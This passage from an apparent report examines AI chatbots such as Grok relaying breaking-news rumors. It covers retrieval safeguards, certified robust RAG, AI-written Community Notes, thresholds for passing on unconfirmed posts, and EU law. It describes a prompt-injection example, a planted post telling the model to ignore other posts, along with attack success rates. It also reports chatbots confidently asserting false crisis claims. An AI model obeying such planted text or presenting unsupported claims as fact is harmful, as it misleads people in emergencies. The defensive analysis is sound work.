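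Xu and colleagues found that 2,100 claims became possible to settle between the earliest evidence and the end of the first day, and only 109 more over the next three days. But they treat that first day as a single step, and they used news and web pages, not social posts. Their test therefore can't show whether a model with access to witnesses' posts would have reached the right answer at nine in the morning or repeated a rumor until noon.

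No published study seems to have compared the same model with and without access to social posts, hour by hour. xAI sells X search and web search separately, so a researcher could make this comparison by giving Grok either or both and repeating the same questions every hour. The questions would have to cover both true and false reports, and include some whose correct answer changes from "nobody knows yet" to "yes" or "no" during the day.

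The timing is harder to arrange, because a search repeated a week later would return corrections that did not exist during the first hours, and some of the false posts would be gone. The researchers would need to have everything ready before a crisis, then start questioning the chatbots within minutes of an event they couldn't predict.

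## Which safeguards reduce the errors, and what do they cost?

A system can start keeping false posts out of its answers during the search. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) proposes multiplying each text's relevance score by a reliability score that developers give its source in advance. Suppose the only eyewitness post about an explosion scores 0.9 for relevance, but its unknown author scores 0.2 for reliability, giving a combined score of 0.18. A news agency's article about last year's explosion might score 0.5 for relevance and 0.9 for reliability, and its combined score of 0.45 would rank it above the eyewitness post. Ranking by source reliability therefore suits claims that need authority, such as a death toll or an evacuation order, better than claims about what anyone at the scene can see.

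Even a source with a strong record can make mistakes. On June 3, 2026, during the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary, the Associated Press's automated feed added about 24,000 votes for one group of candidates a minute before it added the votes for another group, which included the conservative challenger Spencer Pratt. Someone took a screenshot during that minute, and the false claim that Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes spread to millions of people (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*). A search that favored the Associated Press could have returned the same error.

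Favoring official accounts would have helped during the Hawaii tsunami warning but would have done harm after Chile's 2010 earthquake, when the authorities were slower than the public. Favoring local accounts depends on locations that people can fake. Filtering out suspected bots also removes people, about two for every bot in the earlier example with a 10% error rate. It seems safer to use these signals to rank posts lower than to exclude them, because the system can still find a low-ranked post when nothing else matches.

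### Counting origins instead of posts

After a search, a system can try to work out how many independent sources the results contain. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the number of retrieved records from the number of origins behind them, and points out that how records are grouped by origin depends on the claim. If two articles take a death toll from the same agency but each has its own reporter's description of the damage, they count as one source for the toll and two for the damage.

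On a live feed, a program could group posts that share a video, a link, a quoted account or nearly the same wording, then give the model one post from each group. In the earlier example of one witness and three copies, this would lower the estimated probability that the claim is true from 95% to the correct 43%.

No program can tell from the text alone whether four identical posts came from four witnesses or from one witness and three copiers. Wrongly grouping posts as copies is as harmful as failing to group real copies. If four real witnesses all write "huge explosion downtown" and the program treats them as copies, its estimate of the probability of an explosion falls from a correct 95% to a mistaken 43%. Posting times and lists of who follows whom can help, as they did when the Toretter earthquake detector's developers checked whether its witnesses had copied one another.

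A simpler option is to tell the model to discount repeated claims. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) warns that this instruction can also weaken evidence that isn't a copy. It cites earlier work in which statements about sources reduced the effect of separate documents by 0.04 to 0.12 in log-odds, or one to three percentage points for a claim with an even chance of being true. This small loss is worth accepting if the instruction also stops the model from counting one rumor ten times.

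*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a claimed source also changes how much weight a model gives to evidence, even when nothing in the conversation confirms the claim. A model may therefore give too much weight to a post because it begins "Police confirm". It would be better for software to do the grouping from the platform's own records before the model reads anything.

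### Answering from each source separately

Ordinary RAG gives the model all the retrieved texts together, so one malicious text can affect how the model uses the rest. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes RobustRAG, which divides the texts into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. A program then combines the answers. In one version, it counts each important word at most once per answer, discards words that appear in few answers, and has the model write a final answer from the remaining words.

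Suppose ten posts mention a fire at a train station, and the model answers from each post separately. Nine answers name Central Station. The tenth post contains a hidden instruction to ignore other posts and name the airport, and the model names the airport. The program that combines the answers drops "airport" because it appears in only one. The instruction to ignore other posts has no effect because the model read no other posts at the same time.

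Limiting each text's influence allows Xiang and colleagues to certify, for some questions, that the answer will stay correct whatever a limited number of malicious texts contain, even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works. Their main tests allowed one malicious text among ten. On RealtimeQA, a collection of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the researchers could certify correct answers for 38% of the questions. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly, with no certified answers. An attack won't necessarily succeed on a question without a certified answer. When the researchers tried planting false claims and hidden instructions, the attacks succeeded about 10% of the time, down from over 90%.

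The guarantee holds only if useful honest texts outnumber malicious ones. Xiang and colleagues argue that otherwise even a person relying only on those texts couldn't answer accurately. This assumption is reasonable for a web search on a well-covered subject, but it may fail for breaking news on social media. Seven accounts in one pro-Iranian network posted the same picture of Netanyahu within a day, and a search for news of his death might have returned little besides those posts.

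Sincere mistakes are an even bigger problem for a live feed. At 3 a.m. after the Boston bombing suspects' pictures came out, most people naming Sunil Tripathi as a suspect were making an honest mistake. If a system had answered from each of their posts separately, nearly every answer would have named him, and combining the answers would have made the false claim look widely supported. To avoid this, a system would have to group posts by origin before counting their answers.

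Later methods reduce some of RobustRAG's other drawbacks. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each text alone, then uses a second model to check every pair of answers for contradictions. It keeps the largest set of texts whose answers don't contradict one another, breaking ties in favor of higher-ranked texts. The first model then writes the final answer from all the chosen texts together.

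The table shows results for GPT-4o mini with ten retrieved texts. In the attack tests, one of the ten contained a hidden instruction. The biography score is a grade out of 100 that another model gave to longer answers.

| Method | News questions, no attack | News questions, top-ranked text attacked | Biographies, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 77% | 49% | 81 |
| RobustRAG | 71% | 68% | 61 |
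| ReliabilityRAG | 76% | 70% | 80 |

RobustRAG lost six percentage points on short questions and 20 points on biographies, because reducing answers to shared words discards detail. An account of a developing crisis is more like a biography than a short answer, so ReliabilityRAG looks like the better choice.

ReliabilityRAG has a stricter condition, though, because its proof covers only attackers who control at most a fifth of the texts and assumes that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. Shen and colleagues also trust search rankings, on the grounds that search engines have spent decades resisting manipulation, while Xiang and colleagues assume an attacker can change rankings and timestamps. The second assumption seems more appropriate for X, where an operator can buy likes or post last.

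In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reduced attack success to 1% on one set of questions when 20% of the retrieved texts were malicious, with 71% of answers still correct. Their system compares combinations of texts and looks for a cluster with similar meanings that contains more than half of the combinations. Its guarantee requires most combinations to be free of malicious texts, which is a stricter condition than most texts being clean. Ten texts form 45 pairs. With two malicious texts, 28 pairs are clean, but with three, only 21 are, which is fewer than half, so an attacker who controls three of the ten texts can break the guarantee.

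All three methods can discard a lone correct report. If nine posts repeat a rumor and the tenth links to a police denial, the methods can mistake the denial for the attack. The methods that answer from each text separately also need many more calls to the model, about ten for ten texts, plus the calls that combine the answers. A company can run the per-text calls at the same time, so the expense increases more than the response time.

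### Checking pictures and video

None of this helps when the model misreads the picture itself. An earlier copy found by reverse image search is strong evidence that someone has reused old footage. A search that finds no copies is weaker evidence that the footage is new, because search engines haven't indexed everything.

A dispute in October 2025 shows how investigators can strengthen that evidence. After large "No Kings" protests across the United States, some users on X claimed that MSNBC's footage of a Boston crowd was from 2017. BBC Verify searched for several frames and found no copy from before the day of the protest, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. *Ted Cruz said MSNBC footage was from 2017* (Jacobson and Tuquero, 2025) added that four Boston-area television stations had shown similar views that day. An assistant could make the same comparison, but only for events that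 television crews also filmed.

Geolocation, the method Nilo Tabrizy used to place the Minab school video, takes longer and can't date a video. It would not have exposed the Jebel Ali clip.

C2PA, an open standard, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed provenance record of how a file was made and changed. Software can check the signature and detect tampering. But many devices don't create these records, and screenshots and uploads often remove them, so a missing record isn't evidence that a witness's video is fake. A valid record also doesn't prove that the caption is true. Favoring footage with records would also favor witnesses with newer equipment.

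AI-image detectors have the same weakness as bot detectors. If 100 of 1,000 clips are AI-generated, a detector that catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the real ones will flag 135 clips, a third of them real. Google's SynthID avoids some of this guesswork by looking for an invisible watermark, but it can't identify images from generators that don't add one. Neither tool can detect a false caption on real footage.

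*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter rule used by X's AI system for writing Community Notes. A model compares screenshots of the post, including frames from any video, with screenshots of the pages that the proposed note cites. If the note claims that a picture is old, one of those pages must contain exactly the same picture. If applied to Grok's replies, this rule would probably have blocked the claim that the Minab video came from Peshawar, because the linked NBC report showed different footage. But it does not help with a newly generated video that has no earlier original.

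### Making answers easier to check and correct

Users can check an answer that gives a time and a named source, but only if software copies both from the retrieved page. Grok's false claim about the Hawaii tsunami warning included an exact time, which only made it more convincing. If the system had displayed the warning center's latest message and the time it was issued, users could have seen that the warning was still in effect.

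Statements of uncertainty should name the missing evidence. DiResta reports that when users asked about the Los Angeles vote count, Grok at first called the result anomalous but added that the data might be incomplete. Grok could have given a more useful answer by explaining that the figures came from a news feed and that the county's own results would settle the question. Such detail takes longer to read, and people may still share only the part that supports their view.

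Answers also need correcting after people have read them. A company could record which posts each answer relied on, check them again when someone deletes or corrects one, and notify the person who asked. X does something similar for its AI-written notes. If raters haven't yet approved a note, the system tries to write a better one after an hour and again after three. Miller and colleagues report that during 28 days in June 2026, the system reconsidered notes on 36,632 posts and submitted revised notes on 1,363, of which 78 ended up with a visible note as a result. The system was designed to write notes that raters would prefer, not to find factual errors, so this low yield doesn't show that rechecking answers is useless.

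A correction may still miss the people who saw the mistake, as EFE found when Grok's false answer about the agency's Minab footage kept circulating. According to DiResta, Elon Musk has said that X will send direct messages to people who engaged with a post that later receives a note. The same approach could work for Grok's replies, though the messages wouldn't reach people who had seen only a screenshot.

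### Giving the model existing fact-checks

Gains are much larger when someone has already investigated the claim. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated on its six-step scale from "True" to "Pants on Fire". It scored the models by macro F1, which ranges from 0 to 1, penalizes both wrong and missed uses of each rating, and weights all six ratings equally.

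In Stanford's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, standard models working from memory alone scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Extra reasoning added only 0.06 on average, and web search helped OpenAI's models moderately but Google's very little. The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the few summaries most similar to the claim it was checking. Scores rose by an average of 233%, and the best reached 0.90, up from 0.27.

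Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, and the database contained the article about the claim being tested, so the models mostly had to recognize the right summary and repeat its verdict. The results are good evidence that a chatbot should search fact-checks first, but they don't cover claims that nobody has checked. Web search may also make answers less fair. Nearly 99% of the sources cited by the search-enabled models were credible by NewsGuard's ratings, but as a group those sources leaned left, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the models, their search tools or the web itself caused this.

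During the 2026 war, some fact-checks were available early. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking organization, began verifying footage of the Minab school within hours of the strike, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*. Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on February 27, 147 times on February 28 and 214 times on March 1. By April 8, the total was 560, in 17 languages. ASL19 counted mentions and picked out some good answers, but didn't measure how many of the 560 mentions came in correct answers. On February 28 and March 1, Grok was also telling people that the Minab video came from Pakistan or Afghanistan, so having a fact-check available didn't ensure that Grok used it.

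Full Fact's retests are more direct evidence, since several chatbots corrected their answers after Full Fact published. Fact-checkers can make such corrections easier with ClaimReview, a standard way of labeling the claim and verdict on a page so that software can read them. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked AI crawlers and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. Blocking crawlers may leave a chatbot with access to the rumor but not the fact-check.

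### Letting AI write Community Notes

Professional fact-checkers can cover only a small share of viral posts. Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and reports in the 40 days to April 8. Community Notes can cover more, but *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that notes have historically appeared only after about 80% of a post's engagement. X began accepting notes from AI systems in September 2025, with human raters deciding which ones to show.

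AI soon wrote most visible notes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) identified eight AI accounts that wrote between 5% and 10% of visible notes that fall. Indicator found that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3% by May 2026. In June, X's own system, the Community Writer, wrote 52% alone. Miller and colleagues, who work for SpaceXAI, report that the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86% since AI began writing them. In June, 42% of posts with a visible note had no note proposed by a human, so many of them might otherwise have gone uncorrected.

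It is less clear that AI notes are better. In *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study for the R Street Institute think tank, Purnell (2026) examined 31,464 AI notes from the first seven months. X showed 18.0% of them, compared with 8.9% of human notes. Li and Bakker found the reverse for their 1,614 AI notes. But Purnell included human notes on any post, however obscure, while AI writers receive posts that users have already flagged. Li and Bakker compared notes on the same posts, though their later AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human ones.

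Li and Bakker's ratings are the fairer test of quality, and they favored the AI notes, which had more neutral wording and better sources. But raters who found fault with a note called it incorrect in 24.0% of cases for AI and 22.6% for humans, a difference that could easily be chance. The AI's main weakness was correcting things that didn't need it. Critical raters marked 36.6% of AI notes as unnecessary, compared with 25.7% of human ones, often because the system had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

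AI has also done little to shorten the wait for raters to reach a verdict. Purnell found a median of 6.0 hours from writing to verdict for AI notes and 6.3 for human ones. The median post is already about three hours old when it reaches even the fastest of X's feeds for AI writers, although a tenth arrive within nine minutes. A typical AI note would therefore appear long after the first hours, even if the system wrote it instantly.

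Raters stopped some serious mistakes. CJR found one AI note that placed an event in September 2025 "after Trump's presidency ended" and another that called the sitting president a private citizen, and raters approved neither. But raters can also block correct notes when a claim divides them politically. DiResta counted 60 notes on 29 posts about Pratt's supposed zero votes. The posts had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes were accurate, but X showed none of the 60. One inaccurate note came from X's Collaborative Notes tool, in which AI drafts a note and people help improve it. It had confirmed that the screenshot matched what news sites briefly displayed, without checking whether the claim about the votes was true.

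### When one AI relies on another

The false claim that MSNBC's Boston footage dated from 2017 began with a note proposed by an AI contributor called Zesty Walnut Grackle. The note included three links, none of which supported the date. Raters never approved it, but users shared screenshots, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim. Grok repeated it too, apparently after finding the unapproved note, according to BBC Verify (quoted in The Alaska Current, 2025). Someone who saw the note and then asked Grok would have found two AI systems in agreement, although neither had evidence. The AI contributor later corrected itself, but by then the screenshots were circulating.

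An assistant could avoid this mistake by ignoring notes that raters haven't approved, but it would lose some accurate early corrections, including all 51 in the Los Angeles case.

Approved notes can create a less obvious version of the same problem. When people ask "@grok is this true?" under a post, X treats the question as a sign that the post may need a note. The Community Writer, which runs on versions of Grok, may then research the post and write one. If raters approve the note, Grok can cite it as evidence to the next person who asks. Li and Bakker's system also used Grok for research, although an OpenAI model wrote the notes. Human notes can be circular too, since 2.6% of those in their sample linked to Grok.

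Only the human raters and the sources cited in the note can break this loop. The note on the fake airport video helped because it contained information Grok didn't have. A note based on Grok's own research may add nothing, and if Grok misread a video before, it may misread it again when writing the note. An assistant should therefore open the pages a note cites and treat those as the evidence. It should count an AI-written note as independent support only if the note is based on evidence the assistant hadn't already used.

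Rating also depends on volunteers continuing to take part. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected participation in Community Notes from the three months before Grok's introduction. They found that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection afterwards. Three months is a short basis for a trend, and Purnell found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026. But that period began months after Grok's introduction, so the steady numbers don't rule out an earlier fall.

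## When should an assistant pass on an unconfirmed post?

Even with good safeguards, an assistant will often find a post that it can neither confirm nor rule out. Whether to mention it depends on how likely the claim is to be true and how much harm a wrong answer would do.

Suppose relaying a true report has benefit B, relaying a false one does harm H, and saying nothing has value zero. If *p* is the probability that the report is true, relaying it has an expected value of *p*B − (1 − *p*)H. This is positive only when *p* is greater than H/(B + H), so the assistant should pass on the report only above that threshold.

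If a post warns of a possible wildfire near the user, a true warning could save a life, while a false one might waste an hour and cause some worry. With B set to 20 and H to 1, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If a post names a suspected attacker, most people can do little with a correct name, but a false accusation can ruin an innocent person's life. With B set to 1 and H to 50, the threshold is 50/51, or about 98%.

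These values are invented, but the two thresholds stay far apart even if the values change a lot. If the fire warning were worth only 5, its threshold would be 17%. If the harm from a false accusation were only 10, its threshold would still be 91%.

In the earlier calculation, one witness raised the probability of a claim to 43% and four independent witnesses raised it to 95%. With those probabilities, the assistant should mention the fire after one post but withhold the name even after four. Language models are often overconfident, but the assistant doesn't need a precise estimate for either decision. If the true probability were 20% or 70% instead of 43%, neither decision would change. Precision matters more for claims with a threshold near the middle, such as a report that a road is closed.

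### One post can need several decisions

The threshold applies separately to each claim in a post. During Oregon's wildfires in September 2020, the FBI investigated several reports that extremists had started fires and found them untrue. *Responding Quickly and Effectively to New, Incorrect, or Conflicting Information*, a training page from FEMA, the US disaster agency, reproduces a sheriff's complaint that questions about six supposed antifa arrests were overrunning 9-1-1 dispatchers. If a post reported a new fire and accused people of setting it, an assistant could relay the location and leave out the accusation.

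A claim that danger has passed needs a much higher threshold than a warning. If a tsunami warning really has ended, people who hear about it early get home sooner, so B might be 1. If it hasn't, they may return to the shore before the waves arrive, so H might be 20. The threshold is then 95%. Grok made this kind of mistake when it falsely reported that the Hawaii warning had ended.

The threshold also depends on who is asking. Someone hundreds of miles from the wildfire gains little from an early report. If B falls to 0.5, the threshold rises to 67%. A private assistant that knows the user's location can adjust for this, but Grok's replies on X are public, so anyone can read them.

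### Waiting and false alarms

An assistant can also wait until it knows more. Let L be the part of B lost by waiting. If waiting would settle whether the post is true, answering at once is better only when *p* is greater than H/(L + H).

| Situation | L | H | Threshold for answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby wildfire, official word expected in half an hour | 15 | 1 | 6% |
| Nearby wildfire, reliable live alert map available in seconds | 0.1 | 1 | 91% |
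| Attacker's name, police statement expected tomorrow | 0.5 | 50 | 99% |

An assistant should therefore check official alerts first whenever that takes only seconds. If it finds no alert, the question may still be open, and the low threshold for the fire applies again. Waiting helps only if the assistant later returns with an answer. An assistant that tells the user a report is unconfirmed and never follows up has abstained.

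A low threshold produces many false alarms. Of the fire reports at the 5% threshold, 20 out of 21 would be false, and users might start ignoring them. If lost trust added 4 to the harm of each false alarm, H would rise from 1 to 5 and the threshold from 5% to 20%.

False alarms can also burden people who never asked the assistant anything. In 2017, damage to a spillway at California's Oroville Dam led to an evacuation order for communities downstream. Just after 6 p.m., an X (then Twitter) user posted news of the order with a weather map that covered all of Sacramento County, and many people thought the whole county had to leave. Another user was correcting the mistake by 6:30, but the county's 9-1-1 center received a surge of calls in the following hours. The calls stopped after officials corrected the rumor in live videos at 8:50 and broadcasters repeated the correction. The Social Media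 Working Group for Emergency Services and Disaster Management, which advised the US Department of Homeland Security, describes the case in its guidance *Countering False Information on Social Media in Disasters and Emergencies* (2018). If such calls raised H to 10, the wildfire threshold would be 33%.

How much a false alarm damages trust is less clear. Rozdilsky and Baldasaro describe mistaken evacuation alerts during the Los Angeles fires, after which the county acknowledged a serious breach of public trust. They also recall a 2020 alert about a nuclear plant near Toronto that reached millions of phones although nothing had happened there. These alerts were all sent by mistake, and people may be more forgiving of a warning that was reasonable given what anyone knew at the time.

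### What emergency agencies advise

Officials sometimes warn people too late because they fear a false alarm. Water News Network's *California’s Emergency Alert System Has Been A Disaster* describes three such failures. As fire spread in Mendocino County in 2017, staff waited for a supervisor before warning residents. The next year, Santa Barbara County officials hesitated to order blanket evacuations before the Montecito mudslides because they feared panic. Later that year, as the Camp Fire approached Paradise, whole neighborhoods never received an evacuation order.

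California responded with guidelines that favor a low threshold. Officials should "err on the side of protecting the public" when information about a threat is uncertain or conflicting, according to guidelines quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California’s emergency alert system has been a disaster* (2019). The guidelines also state that incomplete information is not a valid reason for delay and that credible warnings rarely cause panic, according to the Idyllwild Town Crier, a local newspaper.

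An assistant can tell someone about smoke nearby without claiming to know the safest way out, but this advice doesn't give it the authority to order an evacuation. California's *Statewide Alert & Warning Guidelines* (2024) gives local officials the job of telling people what to do, since they usually know the situation best. Before sending an emergency alert to phones or broadcasters, officials should ask whether the threat is imminent, whether it could harm a population or area, whether people must act immediately, and whether other channels would be too slow.

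People also rarely act on one warning. They look for confirmation, such as neighbors leaving or the same warning on television. An assistant could easily become that second source. Its confirmation is useful if the assistant has found the official alert, but dangerous if it has found only another copy of the rumor that prompted the question.

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tells health officials to be first, be right and be credible. CDC's *CERC in an Infectious Disease Outbreak* recommends sharing the available facts even when the cause is unknown, and stating what is known, what isn't, and what officials are doing to find out. It also warns that a single incorrect message can cause harmful behavior and reduce trust in later messages. This advice reduces the conflict between speed and accuracy, because officials can report an outbreak before they know its cause.

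### Three ways to mention a report

An assistant can assert a claim, report that people are making it, or point to an official alert.

| | Possible wildfire | Suspected attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Assert the claim | "A fire is burning near Mill Road." | "The attacker is [name]." |
| Report that it circulates | "Two people posted about smoke near Mill Road in the last ten minutes. The county hasn't confirmed a fire." | "People on X are naming a suspect. Police have not identified anyone." |
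| Point to an official source | "The county's alert page, updated at 3:10 p.m., lists no evacuation orders." | "The latest police statement, from 3:10 p.m., names no suspect." |

Reporting the fire as unconfirmed keeps most of the benefit, because a worried user can still look outside or prepare to leave. If it lowered B from 20 to 15 and H from 1 to 0.5, the threshold would fall from 5% to 3%. Calling a named suspect "unconfirmed" reduces the harm much less, because the name still spreads. If it lowered B from 1 to 0.5 and H only from 50 to 40, the threshold would rise from 98% to 99%. The assistant can avoid most of this harm by mentioning the rumor without the name, as in the table. If the user has supplied a name, the assistant can say that police haven't identified that person as a suspect.

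An assistant should include the time of any post it passes on, because a true claim can become outdated. After the 2015 Nepal earthquake, more than 1,000 people shared a Facebook post asking for help for 300 houses in Dhading. According to the Social Media Working Group, that need had already been met, so acting on the post could have diverted aid from somewhere else.

A warning also has to be where people will read it. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* tells users that its AI summaries "can and will make mistakes" and that they should check important information elsewhere, but a warning that applies to every answer can't show which ones are doubtful. In NPR's test, Meta AI gave a specific warning, but not until the sixth paragraph. An assistant should put the uncertainty in the first sentence, where it is harder to miss or crop out of a screenshot.

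An assistant is usually safest pointing to an official alert, provided it has a direct connection to current alerts. The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025) reports that the chatbot of Cal Fire, California's firefighting agency, couldn't tell users about evacuation orders and gave inaccurate information about the containment of particular fires. The R Street Institute's *Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk* proposes that the agency copy evacuation data from county systems and display it. An assistant could do the same without summarizing or interpreting the order. It would still have to confirm that the source was official. In January 2014, for example, fake accounts announced school closures in Fairfax County, Virginia, during a winter storm.

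### Speed, caution and human checking

Elon Musk favors speed and openness, and has encouraged people to use Grok to check any post. In a reply quoted by RTÉ, Grok gave a more detailed argument, saying it prioritized live posts from X "to capture direct voices from all parties, including local opponents". Whether or not Grok works this way, the argument is good in a war, when official sources may be parties to the fighting. Analyses by the New York Times, Reuters, Bellingcat and others suggest that US forces fired the missiles that hit the Minab school. An assistant that waited for the governments involved to agree on what happened might have waited indefinitely.

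The argument supports listening to witnesses, but it doesn't justify favoring posts that are popular or come from paying accounts. Grok had access to live posts and still told people that the Minab video was old. Musk's advice covers "any post", although an accusation of murder needs much more evidence than a report of smoke.

NewsGuard argues for more caution. After chatbots stopped declining its news prompts, it wrote that "eschewing caution has had a real cost", as quoted by Axios. It said chatbots had become more prone to amplify falsehoods during breaking news, when people are most likely to consult them. But its audits test only false claims, so they can't measure what people lose when a chatbot withholds a true warning.

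Declining to answer also doesn't make a rumor disappear. Someone who tags Grok under a video has already seen the video, and a bare refusal leaves them with only the caption and the other replies. The assistant would do better to say what is unconfirmed and where official information will appear. That is probably all it should offer when the rumor names an attacker, but if the rumor is about a nearby fire, it should also describe the unconfirmed report.

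Full Fact's position is less restrictive than outright abstention. It accepts that some people may find chatbots "a useful starting point", but says they can't replace fact-checkers or human judgment. It advises people to find credible primary sources and compare them. That advice is sensible for a disputed photograph, but someone who may have to leave home in ten minutes has little time to follow it.

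Emergency managers and journalists often treat posts as leads for a person to verify. Under the US guidance, agencies should check claims against at least two sources, which can include witnesses and first responders. An agency that decides to address a rumor should acknowledge it, give the facts and direct people to correct information. Nilo Tabrizy worked similarly when she located the Minab video.

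This is the most reliable approach, but it needs trained people, and no newsroom can verify every post that users show to a chatbot. The guidance itself also blames some rumors on officials who withhold information until it is complete. Users can do part of the checking if the assistant tells them what to look for. For a possible fire, it could give the reported location and the time of the post, then link to the county's alerts.

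### Google's rule for breaking news

Google said in a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, that it aims not to show these summaries for hard news, "where freshness and factuality are important". A Google executive repeated in May 2025 that they were "purposefully not triggered for hard news queries", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *AI Overviews Showing For Breaking News More Often And Above Top Stories*. Another Google document says only that they "may not appear" for current events or breaking stories.

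Whether Google follows the rule depends partly on what counts as hard news. In March 2026, AI Overviews appeared for 5.38% of searches about breaking news and major headlines and 60.51% of health searches, according to data in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Show Less Often For Breaking News* (2026). Two months later, the ADM+S Centre (2026), an Australian research center, reported that AI Overviews appeared for nearly half of the political and news-related searches in its study. That study used a broader set of searches, so both figures could be right.

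The rule may be weakening. Tobitt (2026), in *Google adds Top Stories links to many news-related AI summaries*, describes the links Google added in July as a sign that it increasingly uses AI Overviews to summarize breaking news. Leaving out the summary does less harm than having a chatbot refuse to answer, because the user still gets a page of links. But it prevents the system from highlighting a correct emergency alert, so an exception for official warnings would make sense.

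### What EU law requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets no accuracy threshold for individual answers. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). These companies must assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to public security, public health and civic discourse. They can be fined up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

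The European Commission added ChatGPT to this group on August 31, 2026, by designating it a very large online search engine. The same day, it designated Reddit, whose posts some assistants retrieve, a very large online platform. Both have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Earlier in the year, Verfassungsblog (2026) had argued that a service that writes answers instead of listing links should count as a search engine, but treated the legal question as open.

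It isn't settled how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads it as covering the part that retrieves information, not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, say the decision doesn't appear to separate the two. They argue that even if it does, the chat function might be a "related system", whose risks OpenAI must also assess. An answer based on a live search seems to be covered under either reading, but an answer about a pasted screenshot might not be if ChatGPT never searched for anything.

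X is already subject to the strictest rules, but a similar question applies to Grok. CREATe (2026), a research center, asks whether Grok is one of X's related systems. It raised the question over sexualized images, but the answer could also affect Grok's replies about wars and disasters. In January, the European Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to the platform (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

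The DSA also has an emergency procedure, reproduced in Prighter's *Crisis response mechanism*. In extraordinary circumstances that seriously threaten public security or health in a significant part of the EU, the Commission can require large services to assess their contribution to the threat, take measures against it and report back. The companies choose the measures, which can last up to three months and may be extended for three more. The Commission first needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators, so the procedure is unlikely to help in the first hours. It may not apply to a distant war that creates no serious threat within the EU.

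Voluntary protocols prepared in advance could work faster. They can include displaying official crisis information prominently, according to Prighter's *Crisis protocols*. The Commission said in November 2025 that it was preparing a protocol for incidents and crises (eucrim, *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). On November 19, 2026, the European Board for Digital Services (2026) was still discussing the protocol's development.

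The DSA could also help researchers find out why assistants make mistakes. Vermeulen and Lemoine say that ChatGPT's designation will allow approved researchers to request data for studies of systemic risks. If that data included search logs, researchers could see which posts led to a false answer. It's less clear whether the law would help someone harmed by acting on such an answer, since Peers notes that the courts haven't yet decided whether individuals can sue a company for breaking the DSA.
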